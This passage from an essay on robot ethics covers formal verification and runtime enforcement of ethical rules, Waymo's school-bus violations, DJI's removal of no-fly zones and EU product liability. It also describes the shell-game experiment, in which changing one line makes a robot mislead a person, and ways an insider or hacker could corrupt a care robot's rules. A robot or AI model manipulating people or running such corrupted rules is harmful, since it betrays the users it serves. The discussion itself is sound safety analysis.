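| Busy road | Hurts people | 3 |
| Greenhouse | Damages property | 2 |
| Airfield, against the direction of traffic | Breaks the Rules of the Air | 1 |

Let V(p) be the rank of the worst violation that the program predicts from plan p, or 0 if it predicts none. The property requires that the aircraft carry out p only if V(p) ≤ V(q) for every other available plan q. Here the aircraft may break the Rules of the Air, because every other plan breaks something more important. If it could also land legally in an empty field, that plan would have V = 0 and the aircraft would have to choose it.

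The word "knows" in the summary matters because the property covers only what the aircraft has detected. If its camera misses a family having a picnic in the field, V is still 0, and the aircraft can land on them without violating the property.

Even a program that detects its surroundings correctly and follows its ethical theory correctly can do something its makers never wanted. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that uses the principle of double effect, under which a bad consequence may be acceptable as a side effect but never as the means to a good one. A fire starts at night. The program assigns people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. People need light to get out, so the lights are a means to their safety. The principle therefore forbids switching them on, although the total value would be +9, and the house doesn't evacuate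 anyone.

Engineers could have proved that the program applied double effect correctly. Stakeholders might have approved the settings too, since few people would object to a small penalty for wasting electricity. Dennis and Fisher therefore want engineers to check specific scenarios as well, such as whether the house always tries to evacuate in a fire, by day or by night. A fire is an easy scenario to choose because everyone agrees on the right answer, but choosing a scenario for a woman who refuses help would be harder.

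### The robot that called too late

Calinescu and colleagues checked a design for the ALMI care robot against R3, the original rule about falls. Under R3, if the robot finds the user on the floor and she agrees to a call, it must call within four minutes.

The engineers describe the design in RoboChart, a diagram notation. Software translates the diagrams into a mathematical language that marks time with an event called "tock", which stands for one minute in this example. If the model checker finds a sequence of events that breaks the rule, it prints the sequence as a counterexample.

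In the design, the engineers had mistakenly given the robot's current task priority over emergencies. The checker found this sequence:

| Minutes after the fall | Events in the model |
|---|---|
| Before the fall | It is meal time and the user isn't busy, so the robot tells her; a minute later it starts to fetch the ingredients |
| 0 | The user is on the floor |
| 3 | The robot abandons the fetching |
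| 5 | The user agrees to a call and the robot makes it |

The call is a minute late in this sequence, even though the robot doesn't finish its task. It gives up fetching after three minutes, and two more minutes pass before it gets the user's answer and makes the call.

Trials could easily miss this fault. The robot normally responds to a fall at once, so an actor who fell while it was idle would get a prompt call every time. The engineers can also use the counterexample to see what caused the delay. They could make the robot drop the ingredients after two minutes, which would cut this sequence to exactly four minutes, but a user who took longer to answer would still get a late call. In a better design, the robot would drop the task immediately. The engineers would then run the checker again, because the change might introduce a new fault.

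If the corrected design passes, software can turn the RoboChart model into program code, which reduces the risk that a programmer makes a mistake while copying the design. The built robot still differs from the model in other ways. In the model, the event HumanOnFloor just happens, but in the kitchen a camera has to see the woman, who may be behind the table. If the camera takes two minutes to find her, the robot can call six minutes after she fell without breaking its four-minute rule.

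The answer to the robot's question has the same weakness. In the model, humanAssents is either true or false, but the built robot must infer her answer from microphone input, and may get it wrong. Calinescu and colleagues list connecting such abstract facts to a robot's low-level actions as an unsolved engineering problem. They suggest using detailed simulations of the robot and its surroundings, but nobody has yet worked out how to link those simulations formally to the rules.

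### The gap between a model and a kitchen

Poor perception limits what engineers can prove about a device's behaviour. Suppose a robot's camera detects 98 falls out of 100, and engineers prove that the robot always responds correctly to a fall it has detected. The proof doesn't cover the other two falls, where the rule never applies and the robot may carry on with what it was doing.

The camera's software is usually a neural network, and engineers can't prove it correct because they have no exact definition of a fallen person to check it against. Dennis and Fisher say attempts to verify learned systems produce probabilities that rest on strong assumptions. They think formal verification of purely learned ethical behaviour may not currently be possible. Existing methods do work when a system learns explicit rules, as the Andersons' program does.

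Engineers can therefore use a network to detect whether the woman is on the floor and a separate, short program to apply the rule. They can prove that the program obeys the rule, and test the network to estimate how often it is wrong. This works less well for newer robots in which one large network both interprets the scene and chooses the movement, because there is no short program to check.

Even when perception is perfect, the number of possible situations makes verification difficult. On a grid of 25 squares, a robot and two humans have 15,625 possible arrangements if they can share squares. The arena in the Bristol trials, divided into one-centimetre squares, would allow about 62 trillion, not counting differences in speed and direction.

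Engineers deal with this by using coarser models, as Dennis and colleagues did with their grid, but a coarse model can behave very differently from the real device. In their model, the robot could cross the whole grid in one step, which they give as the main reason its rescue rate differed so much from the rate in the physical trials. It seems best to check a small component exhaustively, as they did in their second experiment, and not to expect a proof about an entire robot working in a kitchen.

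### Enforcing rules while the device runs

Runtime enforcement avoids the need to examine every situation in advance, because a separate component only has to deal with the situation the device is in. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* describes such a component for SLEEC rules. It has three main parts, which run in a loop:

- The monitor reads the robot's sensors and turns the readings into the facts that the rules use, such as whether the patient is exercising.
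- The enforcer applies a formal model of the rules to these facts and works out what the robot must do. The model also defines vague terms, for example by counting a room at 26°C or above as too warm.
- The executor translates the result into tasks and sends them to the robot's control software, which gives them priority over whatever it had planned.

This enforcer can start an action, such as alerting a nurse, as well as restrict one, whereas Arkin's governor mainly restricts what an aircraft may do. Engineers can change the rules without altering the robot's main program, even while the robot is running.

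The team tested it on nine rules for a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes exercise and keep to a diet in a rehabilitation centre. They generated 750 cases with random combinations of facts and worked out beforehand what the rules required in each. The enforcer gave the expected result every time.

Speed doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle to enforcing the rules. Enforcement took 76 milliseconds on average and at most 104. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about a metre and a half in 104 milliseconds, and a delay that short would hardly affect a care robot. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but a set about as large as a published one with 39 rules took only about 15 milliseconds to evaluate.

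The perfect score shows that the software applies its rules consistently. It doesn't show that the rules are good, because the expected answers came from the same rules. One of the nine controls what happens when a patient stops exercising:

1. The robot shows the next exercise after a minute.
2. Unless she did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case it encourages her.
3. Unless it has already encouraged her, in which case it asks her how she wants to continue.
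4. Unless the exercises have caused a physical problem, in which case it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

In the formal version, an exception counts only if all the exceptions before it are true. A patient who completed every repetition and then had chest pain would therefore get the next exercise after a minute's rest, and the test would mark this as correct. The team chose the order so that the robot would respond in proportion to the problem. They say severe physical problems belong in the robot's ordinary program, outside these rules. That division is reasonable, but it makes the patient's safety depend on software that the enforcer doesn't check.

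The tests also simulated the robot's perception, so every fact reached the enforcer without error. On a real robot, the monitor relies on the robot's own sensors. If the microphone picks up "don't call" as "do call", both the robot and the enforcer will treat the woman as having agreed. A second source of information would help with some mistakes, such as a pendant that detects falls and could alert the enforcer when the camera misses one, but the pendant couldn't detect whether the woman wanted a call.

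The team also tried the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid from PAL Robotics, and the robot took the right actions. This prototype doesn't yet enforce time limits, so it would not have prevented the late call that the model checker found in the ALMI design.

### Waymo and the school buses

American school buses have flashing red lights and an arm with a stop sign that swings out while children get on or off. In Texas, as in other states, drivers must stop for these signals and stay stopped. Nobody disputes this rule. Waymo's driverless taxis normally stopped, but in the autumn of 2025 some of them set off again while the arm was still out.

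The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report of one such incident in Atlanta. NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and thought similar incidents had probably happened before. Tanya Topka, who directs its defects office, later wrote to Waymo about a letter citing 19 incidents in Austin. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports six more that public schools in Atlanta recorded. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing.

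Waymo filed a recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company lists 12 traffic citations connected with the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. This figure is lower than the schools' count, possibly because citations and school records measure different things.

The cause was a conflict between two good rules. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. This had caused no known trouble with stopped buses until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After the change, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would then drive off to get out of the way.

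Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. Between 5 and 17 November the company updated every affected car so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over getting out of the way. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall, its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That is the company's own figure, and even if it is right, a car with a very good crash record can still break a particular rule.

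The Washington Times (2025) reported that school officials in Austin had pointed to at least three more violations after the update. Another, on 12 January 2026, had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop, and nobody crashed.

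In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as finding that "a majority of incidents" happened after the date of the remedy. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March 2026.

That finding could be true even if the update helped a great deal, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the update, while nearly a year passed between the update and the new inquiry. Judging the update would require the number of incidents per mile before and after it. Bot Mutiny, a small website that read the filing, reports in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) that the total is hidden. It is also unclear how many of the later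 incidents had the original cause. The agency has opened an inquiry but has not concluded that the remedy failed.

A model checker might well have found the original fault if engineers had used it to check whether a car could ever start moving while a bus had its stop arm out. It would have tested the case where the arm is out and the car's software registers the car as blocking the bus, even if the prediction software of the time never produced that case. Road tests of the earlier software would have missed the fault because the conflict had no effect until the predictions changed.

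The same proof would not have prevented the January violation. The decision program could have been correct, since it stopped the vehicle, sent a query about the signals and drove on only after the assistant answered that there were none. A model would have revealed the danger only if the engineers had built in the possibility of wrong answers from the assistant.

Both sources of error appear in a later recall for another fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that cars could drive into motorway construction zones at speed because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. A proof about priorities could address the first cause, but recognising the zone requires better perception.

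### What testing, proof and monitoring can establish

Testing can estimate how often a device fails. If a robot completes n independent trials without a failure, engineers can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 3/n of such situations. For 750 trials the limit is 0.4%. The limit applies to real use only if the trials resemble real use, and random combinations of simulated facts do not resemble it.

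A low fault rate isn't enough for a large fleet, because at two million miles a week, a once-in-a-million-miles fault will occur about twice a week. To be 95% confident that a fault was rarer than that, Waymo would have to drive about three million miles without seeing it, and drive them again after any update that might affect it.

A proof can rule out a fault completely, but only for the program and assumptions in the model. An update can make either out of date. If Waymo's engineers had assumed in a proof that the software never classifies a waiting car as blocking a school bus, the August release would have made that assumption false.

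Runtime enforcement works with the facts of the moment, as far as the sensors report them, and can act before the harm is done. These differences affect which faults each method is likely to catch:

| Fault | Testing | Model checking | Runtime enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI robot calls too late | Only if someone falls during another task | Found it | Could interrupt the task, if it enforced time limits |
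| Waymo car moves off to clear the way for a bus | Only if a test triggers that prediction | Probably, if the model includes both rules | Could hold the car still while it detects the stop arm |
| Remote assistant wrongly reports no signals | Only if tests include human mistakes | Only if the model includes them | Not if it accepts the assistant's answer |
| Smart home won't evacuate at night | Any fire drill after dark | Yes, if engineers check that scenario | No, because it would enforce the faulty rule |

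Makers also need to watch what their devices do after release. Waymo's own monitoring found the first known event, on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. The company could update every affected car within two weeks because it owns them all. Outsiders found many of the other violations, partly because the buses have cameras that film vehicles passing the stop arm. A private kitchen usually has no camera except the robot's. If the robot fails to detect that the woman is on the floor, its log will show nothing unusual, and the maker will learn about the fault only if she or her daughter reports it.

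## Whether built-in rules prevent misuse, and who is responsible when they fail

A robot's log may also show nothing unusual if somebody has changed its rules on purpose. Suppose a nephew who is stealing from the woman edits R3 so that the robot never calls anyone. The robot would follow the edited rule perfectly, and a runtime enforcer would help ensure that it did.

Some supporters of machine ethics hope that moral machines will prevent people from misusing them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject this as a reason to build such machines, using the example of a car that tests its driver's breath. A drunk woman is trying to escape a violent partner in the car. If the car has a strict rule against drunk driving, it won't start. If it weighs the consequences, it might start and save her, but she might then kill two other people on the road.

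In the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, Neely agrees that preventing misuse is a bad reason to build moral machines. She points out that anyone can drop a heavy object out of a window onto somebody's head, yet nobody concludes that all objects should be light. She thinks a care robot might need to judge whether to fetch its user a fourth glass of wine, because the answer could differ for a patient in palliative care. Her reason there is good care, and the robot's judgment doesn't protect against someone who can edit its program.

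### The shell-game experiment

In a shell game, a player bets on which cup hides a ball, and the person running the game is usually cheating. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, imagine a robot with X-ray vision that helps the player by pointing to the right cup. They built a version with two Naos, the small humanoids that the Andersons also used. A red Nao stood in for the player and a blue one was her assistant.

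The arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres and had two marked positions that served as buttons, which a robot pressed by walking onto them. In each trial one button was right and the other wrong, and only the assistant had this information. The "human" set off towards one of the buttons.

About once a second, the assistant compared five actions: do nothing, walk to the left button, walk to the right button, point left or point right. It used the same loop of generating, predicting and evaluating actions as the consequence engine. It inferred the human's target from the direction she was moving, and assumed she would go wherever it pointed. It also assumed the two robots would stop if they came within half a metre of each other.

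The program then scored where each robot would end up:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the robot's final distance from the wrong button in metres. The 10 sets how steeply the score rises, and 0.25 is the distance at which the score reaches one half. A robot that ends on the wrong button scores 1 / (1 + e^2.5), or about 0.076, while one that ends a metre away scores 1 / (1 + e^−7.5), or about 0.999.

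Each action therefore has two scores, q_h for the human and q_e for the assistant. The assistant takes the action with the highest total, as long as the best and worst totals differ by more than 0.2. Vanderelst and Winfield changed only the line that works out the total:

| Assistant | Total | Human heads for the right button | Human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | q_h | Does nothing | Points to the right button, and she switches |
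| Selfish | q_e | Walks to the right button and blocks her | Walks to the right button and leaves her to go wrong |
| Harmful | −q_h | Points to the wrong button, and she switches | Does nothing |

Suppose the human is heading for the wrong button. Doing nothing scores 0.076 for her and pointing to the right button scores 0.999, so the helpful assistant points. The harmful assistant's totals for the same two actions are −0.076 and −0.999. The first is higher, so it lets her carry on. The selfish assistant ignores her score.

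Vanderelst and Winfield show three runs for each combination of assistant and starting choice, 18 in all. The harmful assistant succeeded because the other Nao was programmed to follow every gesture. A person would probably stop trusting the robot after losing once or twice. The experiment is good evidence of how little code separates a helpful robot from a harmful one, but it doesn't measure how well a robot could manipulate people.

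### What the result counts against

In 2016 Vanderelst and Winfield still supported building ethical robots, but they concluded that engineering can't prevent misuse and that governments need to regulate robots by law. Without regulation, they wrote, ethical robots would increase the risk of malpractice. In the 2018 version of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, they wrote that even strong governance leaves "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars.

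The 2016 conclusion seems right. Someone who can rewrite a rule can reverse it, and no other rule in the same program will reliably stop them. But the same is true of ordinary safety features, such as the limit on the force of a robot's arm. That limit is also a number in a program, and few people would say engineers should leave it out because a criminal could raise it. So far, the result is only a reason not to rely on built-in rules alone.

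The 2018 conclusion holds only if ethical robots are more dangerous than other robots when somebody tampers with them. One argument for this is that an ethical robot has to predict what people want and will do, and those abilities can also be used to hurt them. This argument was stronger when ordinary robots lacked such abilities, but makers now put large neural networks into robots so that they can hold conversations and follow instructions. A robot that can persuade the woman to take her pills could also persuade her to stop taking them, whether or not it has ethical rules.

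The other argument, which Winfield makes in Poulsen and colleagues, is that an ethical robot's rules take up a few lines of code, which become "a single point of vulnerability". Vanderelst and Winfield accept that hackers can attack any robot, but they think a robot without explicit ethics is much harder to turn into a weapon.

How much this matters depends on what the rule does. In the shell game, the score determined everything the robot assistant did, so reversing the score's sign reversed the robot's purpose. R3 only limits a robot that already has other goals. If the nephew deletes it, the robot behaves as it would have if its makers had never added the rule. He could do worse by removing the word "not" before humanAssents. After a fall, the robot would then refuse to call for anyone who asked for help, but its other behaviour would not change. Rules that restrict a robot therefore seem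 safer than a single moral score for it to maximise. Keeping the rules in one place also makes them easier for inspectors to check and for engineers to protect.

### Protecting the rules

Vanderelst and Winfield divide the risk of misuse by who might corrupt the rules. The manufacturer might corrupt them to exploit vulnerable users, much as Volkswagen cheated in diesel emissions tests. Vanderelst and Winfield see no technical protection against this, though fear of exposure and standards such as BS 8611 might discourage it.

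Users and support engineers might choose harmful settings, deliberately or by mistake. Vanderelst and Winfield would prevent this by hard-coding the rules so that neither group can change them. That would rule out the adjustable care robot that Ramanayake and Nallur propose. A compromise would be to let users adjust the weights within limits that only the maker can change.

Hackers are the most serious risk, because they could change the rules of a whole fleet of cars at once. To guard against this, the maker could encrypt the rules or make each robot authenticate them with a secure server, for example by sending a digital fingerprint of its rules for the server to compare with the approved version.

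It is harder to decide what the robot should do if the check fails. In the 2016 version, a failed check disables the whole robot, while in the 2018 version it disables only the ethical rules. Neither is right for every device. A care robot that shut down whenever its internet connection failed could not call for help if a woman fell during the outage. A robot that dropped R3 and worked as a plain fall alarm would still make the call. But if a failed check turns off the ethical rules, an attacker could turn them off by blocking the connection, without breaking the encryption.

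Vanderelst and Winfield think such protections are feasible but wouldn't deter the most determined hackers, who might steal the keys. Authentication also proves only that the maker approved the rules. It would have accepted the faulty Waymo software that let cars drive around stopped school buses, and any harmful rule the maker had written.

### DJI removes its no-fly zones

A maker can also remove a rule. DJI, a Chinese company with about 70% of the global drone market, introduced no-fly zones in 2013, which its human-piloted drones enforced automatically. Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories* describes how a drone wouldn't take off inside a restricted zone, and would slow down and hover if it came near one in flight. This is a legal and safety rule more than an ethical one, but it is a rare example of a commercial device that protects other people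 by overriding its user's instructions.

On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced its no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that pilots can ignore. Four days earlier, a DJI drone had hit a plane fighting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. The collision made a hole in the wing, stopped all aerial firefighting for half an hour and put the plane out of service for four days, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *Drone company's software will no longer stop flights over wildfires*. DJI says it had planned the change months before.

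The main reason DJI (2025) gives is the principle that an aircraft's operator has final responsibility for it. In a reply to critics, DJI adds that no regulator had made geofencing compulsory in more than a decade. Regulators had chosen other measures, such as training and Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast the equivalent of a number plate. The company's zones also didn't always match the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) official maps.

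The zones also caused delays. A pilot with instant approval from the FAA still had to wait for someone at DJI to unlock the drone. DroneXL (2025) quotes DJI's Wayne Baker on a search for a missing autistic child in bad weather, when the rescuers had no time to deal with permissions. DJI had no documented case of a delay causing a death. TechSpot reports that Adam Welsh, DJI's head of policy, admitted that the work of handling unlock requests was growing "exponentially". The company denies that saving money was the main reason for lifting the restrictions.

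Brett Schreiber, a San Diego lawyer, told NBC 7 San Diego that DJI had consciously chosen to be less safe, because warnings are the least effective option. Brendan Schulman, who once held Welsh's job, said there was substantial evidence that geofencing had improved aviation safety. He was especially worried about pilots who know little about airspace restrictions.

Welsh replies to the critics that geofencing was never going to stop a bad actor, who could disable it. That is probably true, but it doesn't answer Schulman, whose concern is careless pilots. Someone flying a new drone near a fire to get a better view might not read a warning, but a drone that wouldn't move would have stopped them. The zones clearly let many drones through, but the available figures don't settle the matter because nobody knows how many drones the zones kept out. California's fire service counted 125 drone incursions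 over wildfires from 2018 to 2024, then 168 in a few days over the Palisades and Eaton fires, all before the change.

Baker's example supports a narrower change. DJI could have added an exception for registered rescue teams and kept the block for everyone else, although it would still have needed staff to check who qualified.

DJI also claims that the system was always for education, not enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with blocking drones from taking off. *DJI creates no-fly zones around airports*, a report on the earlier European zones, mentions that the company consulted aviation organisations when it created the system, but this gave those organisations no power to make DJI keep it.

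DJI has since extended the change, and began replacing its remaining no-fly zones worldwide on 17 November 2025. It planned to close the unlocking service in early 2026. In the European Union, benchmark.pl's *Drony DJI z nową funkcją w Europie. Współpraca z EASA* reports that from January 2026 DJI's officially classified drones rely only on the maps that national authorities publish. TRT World reports that EU officials also want to be able to link every drone to its operator, and to lower the weight at which regulation applies from 250 grams to 100 grams.

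### Who takes the blame

Popular Science suggests that DJI, by leaving the decision to pilots, may be freeing itself from blame when a drone goes somewhere it shouldn't. Critics of built-in ethics usually worry about the opposite case, in which a maker adds a rule and then blames the machine. In *Robots – Ethical by Design*, Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü describe the common concern that people may stop taking responsibility themselves if engineers build something like it into a robot.

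The Andersons, by contrast, want the blame to stay with designers and builders. Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü agree that ethical robots don't reduce engineers' responsibility. They cite draft rules from an effort led by Keith Miller, under which everyone who designs, develops, deploys or knowingly uses a computing device shares moral responsibility for its foreseeable effects.

This is a good account of who should take the blame, but it can't stop people from trying to shift it. The pilot whose drone hit the firefighting plane agreed to plead guilty to flying it unsafely. His lawyers said that he had relied on DJI's geofencing, that it had failed, and that this was a mitigating factor. If people can blame a simple no-fly zone, they will find it easier to blame a robot that its maker advertises as ethical.

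Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü want less emphasis on blame. They would treat a robot as one member of an organisation, with "functional" responsibility for its tasks, and they take aviation and nuclear power as models. When something goes wrong in such an organisation, people look for the cause before they look for someone to blame, and if reprogramming a robot makes it safe, there is no point in punishing it. This is a sensible way to prevent further accidents, but it is less satisfactory for someone who has already been hurt, especially since Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü also say that it is generally impossible to blame one person in modern systems.

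Explicit rules can make it easier to find who is responsible. If the robot obeys R3 and leaves a concussed woman on the floor, investigators can identify the rule from its log and use the consultation records to find out who chose assent as the proxy for autonomy. They would have no such records for a neural network that had learned to respect refusals. But consultation also creates more people to share the blame. The engineers can blame the stakeholders for choosing the rule, and the stakeholders can reply that nobody explained what the robot would do after a blow to the head. To avoid this, someone at the company should have to approve the final rules and answer for them, as under BS 8611.

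### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

An injured person can receive compensation without anyone first deciding who deserves blame. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It requires a claimant to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

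The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it is built into a device or supplied separately. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, its cybersecurity, its ability to keep learning after sale and the particular needs of the people it is meant for. If the product is meant to prevent harm, they must also consider whether it failed to do so.

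Suppose the woman falls and hits her head. She says "don't call", the robot obeys R3, and by morning bleeding in her skull has caused permanent damage. Her lawyers would argue that people are entitled to expect a care robot to allow for confusion after a fall, particularly if the company sells it to people with cognitive impairments. If they made a plausible case, the court could order the company to hand over relevant evidence, which might include the robot's logs and the consultation records. If the company refused, the court would presume that the robot was defective. The court could also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology made proof excessively difficult and her lawyers showed that the defect or link was likely.

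The company might reply that users, carers and a nurse had all approved R3. The directive doesn't list their approval as a defence. A maker can escape liability if the defect results from complying with legal requirements, but these don't include voluntary standards or rules agreed in a consultation. That defence might work if a law required robots to respect refusals for four minutes. R3 would then have come from a legislature, and the consultation would matter only if it had influenced the law.

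The consultation records could still affect the case. They might help persuade a court that people reasonably expect a robot to respect a refusal, although the test is what the public is entitled to expect, not what one group accepted. They could also damage the company's case. Makers can normally plead that nobody could have discovered a defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That would be hard to argue if the minutes recorded the nurse's warning about concussion.

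The directive also covers rules that change after sale. A maker can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from software or updates under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A company that introduced a dangerous conflict between rules in an update, as Waymo did in the United States, could therefore be liable in the EU. A maker that removed a protective rule, as DJI did, wouldn't automatically be liable, because a court would still have to decide whether people were entitled to expect the protection.

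If a hacker exploits a security flaw that makes a robot defective, the maker can't reduce its liability to the victim by blaming the hacker. It also can't exclude that liability in the terms of sale, for example by making the customer accept the robot's ethical settings.

The directive covers only some of the harm that a bad rule can do. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of personal data files, but not for a breach of privacy alone or the indignity of having a machine ignore their wishes. The company may have to pay for a brain injury if the robot wrongly obeys the woman's refusal. It will probably owe nothing under the directive, though other laws may apply, if the robot wrongly overrides her and calls the daughter who steals from her. A company that wanted to reduce its legal risk would have a reason to delete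 the exception for refusals and sell her a plain fall alarm.
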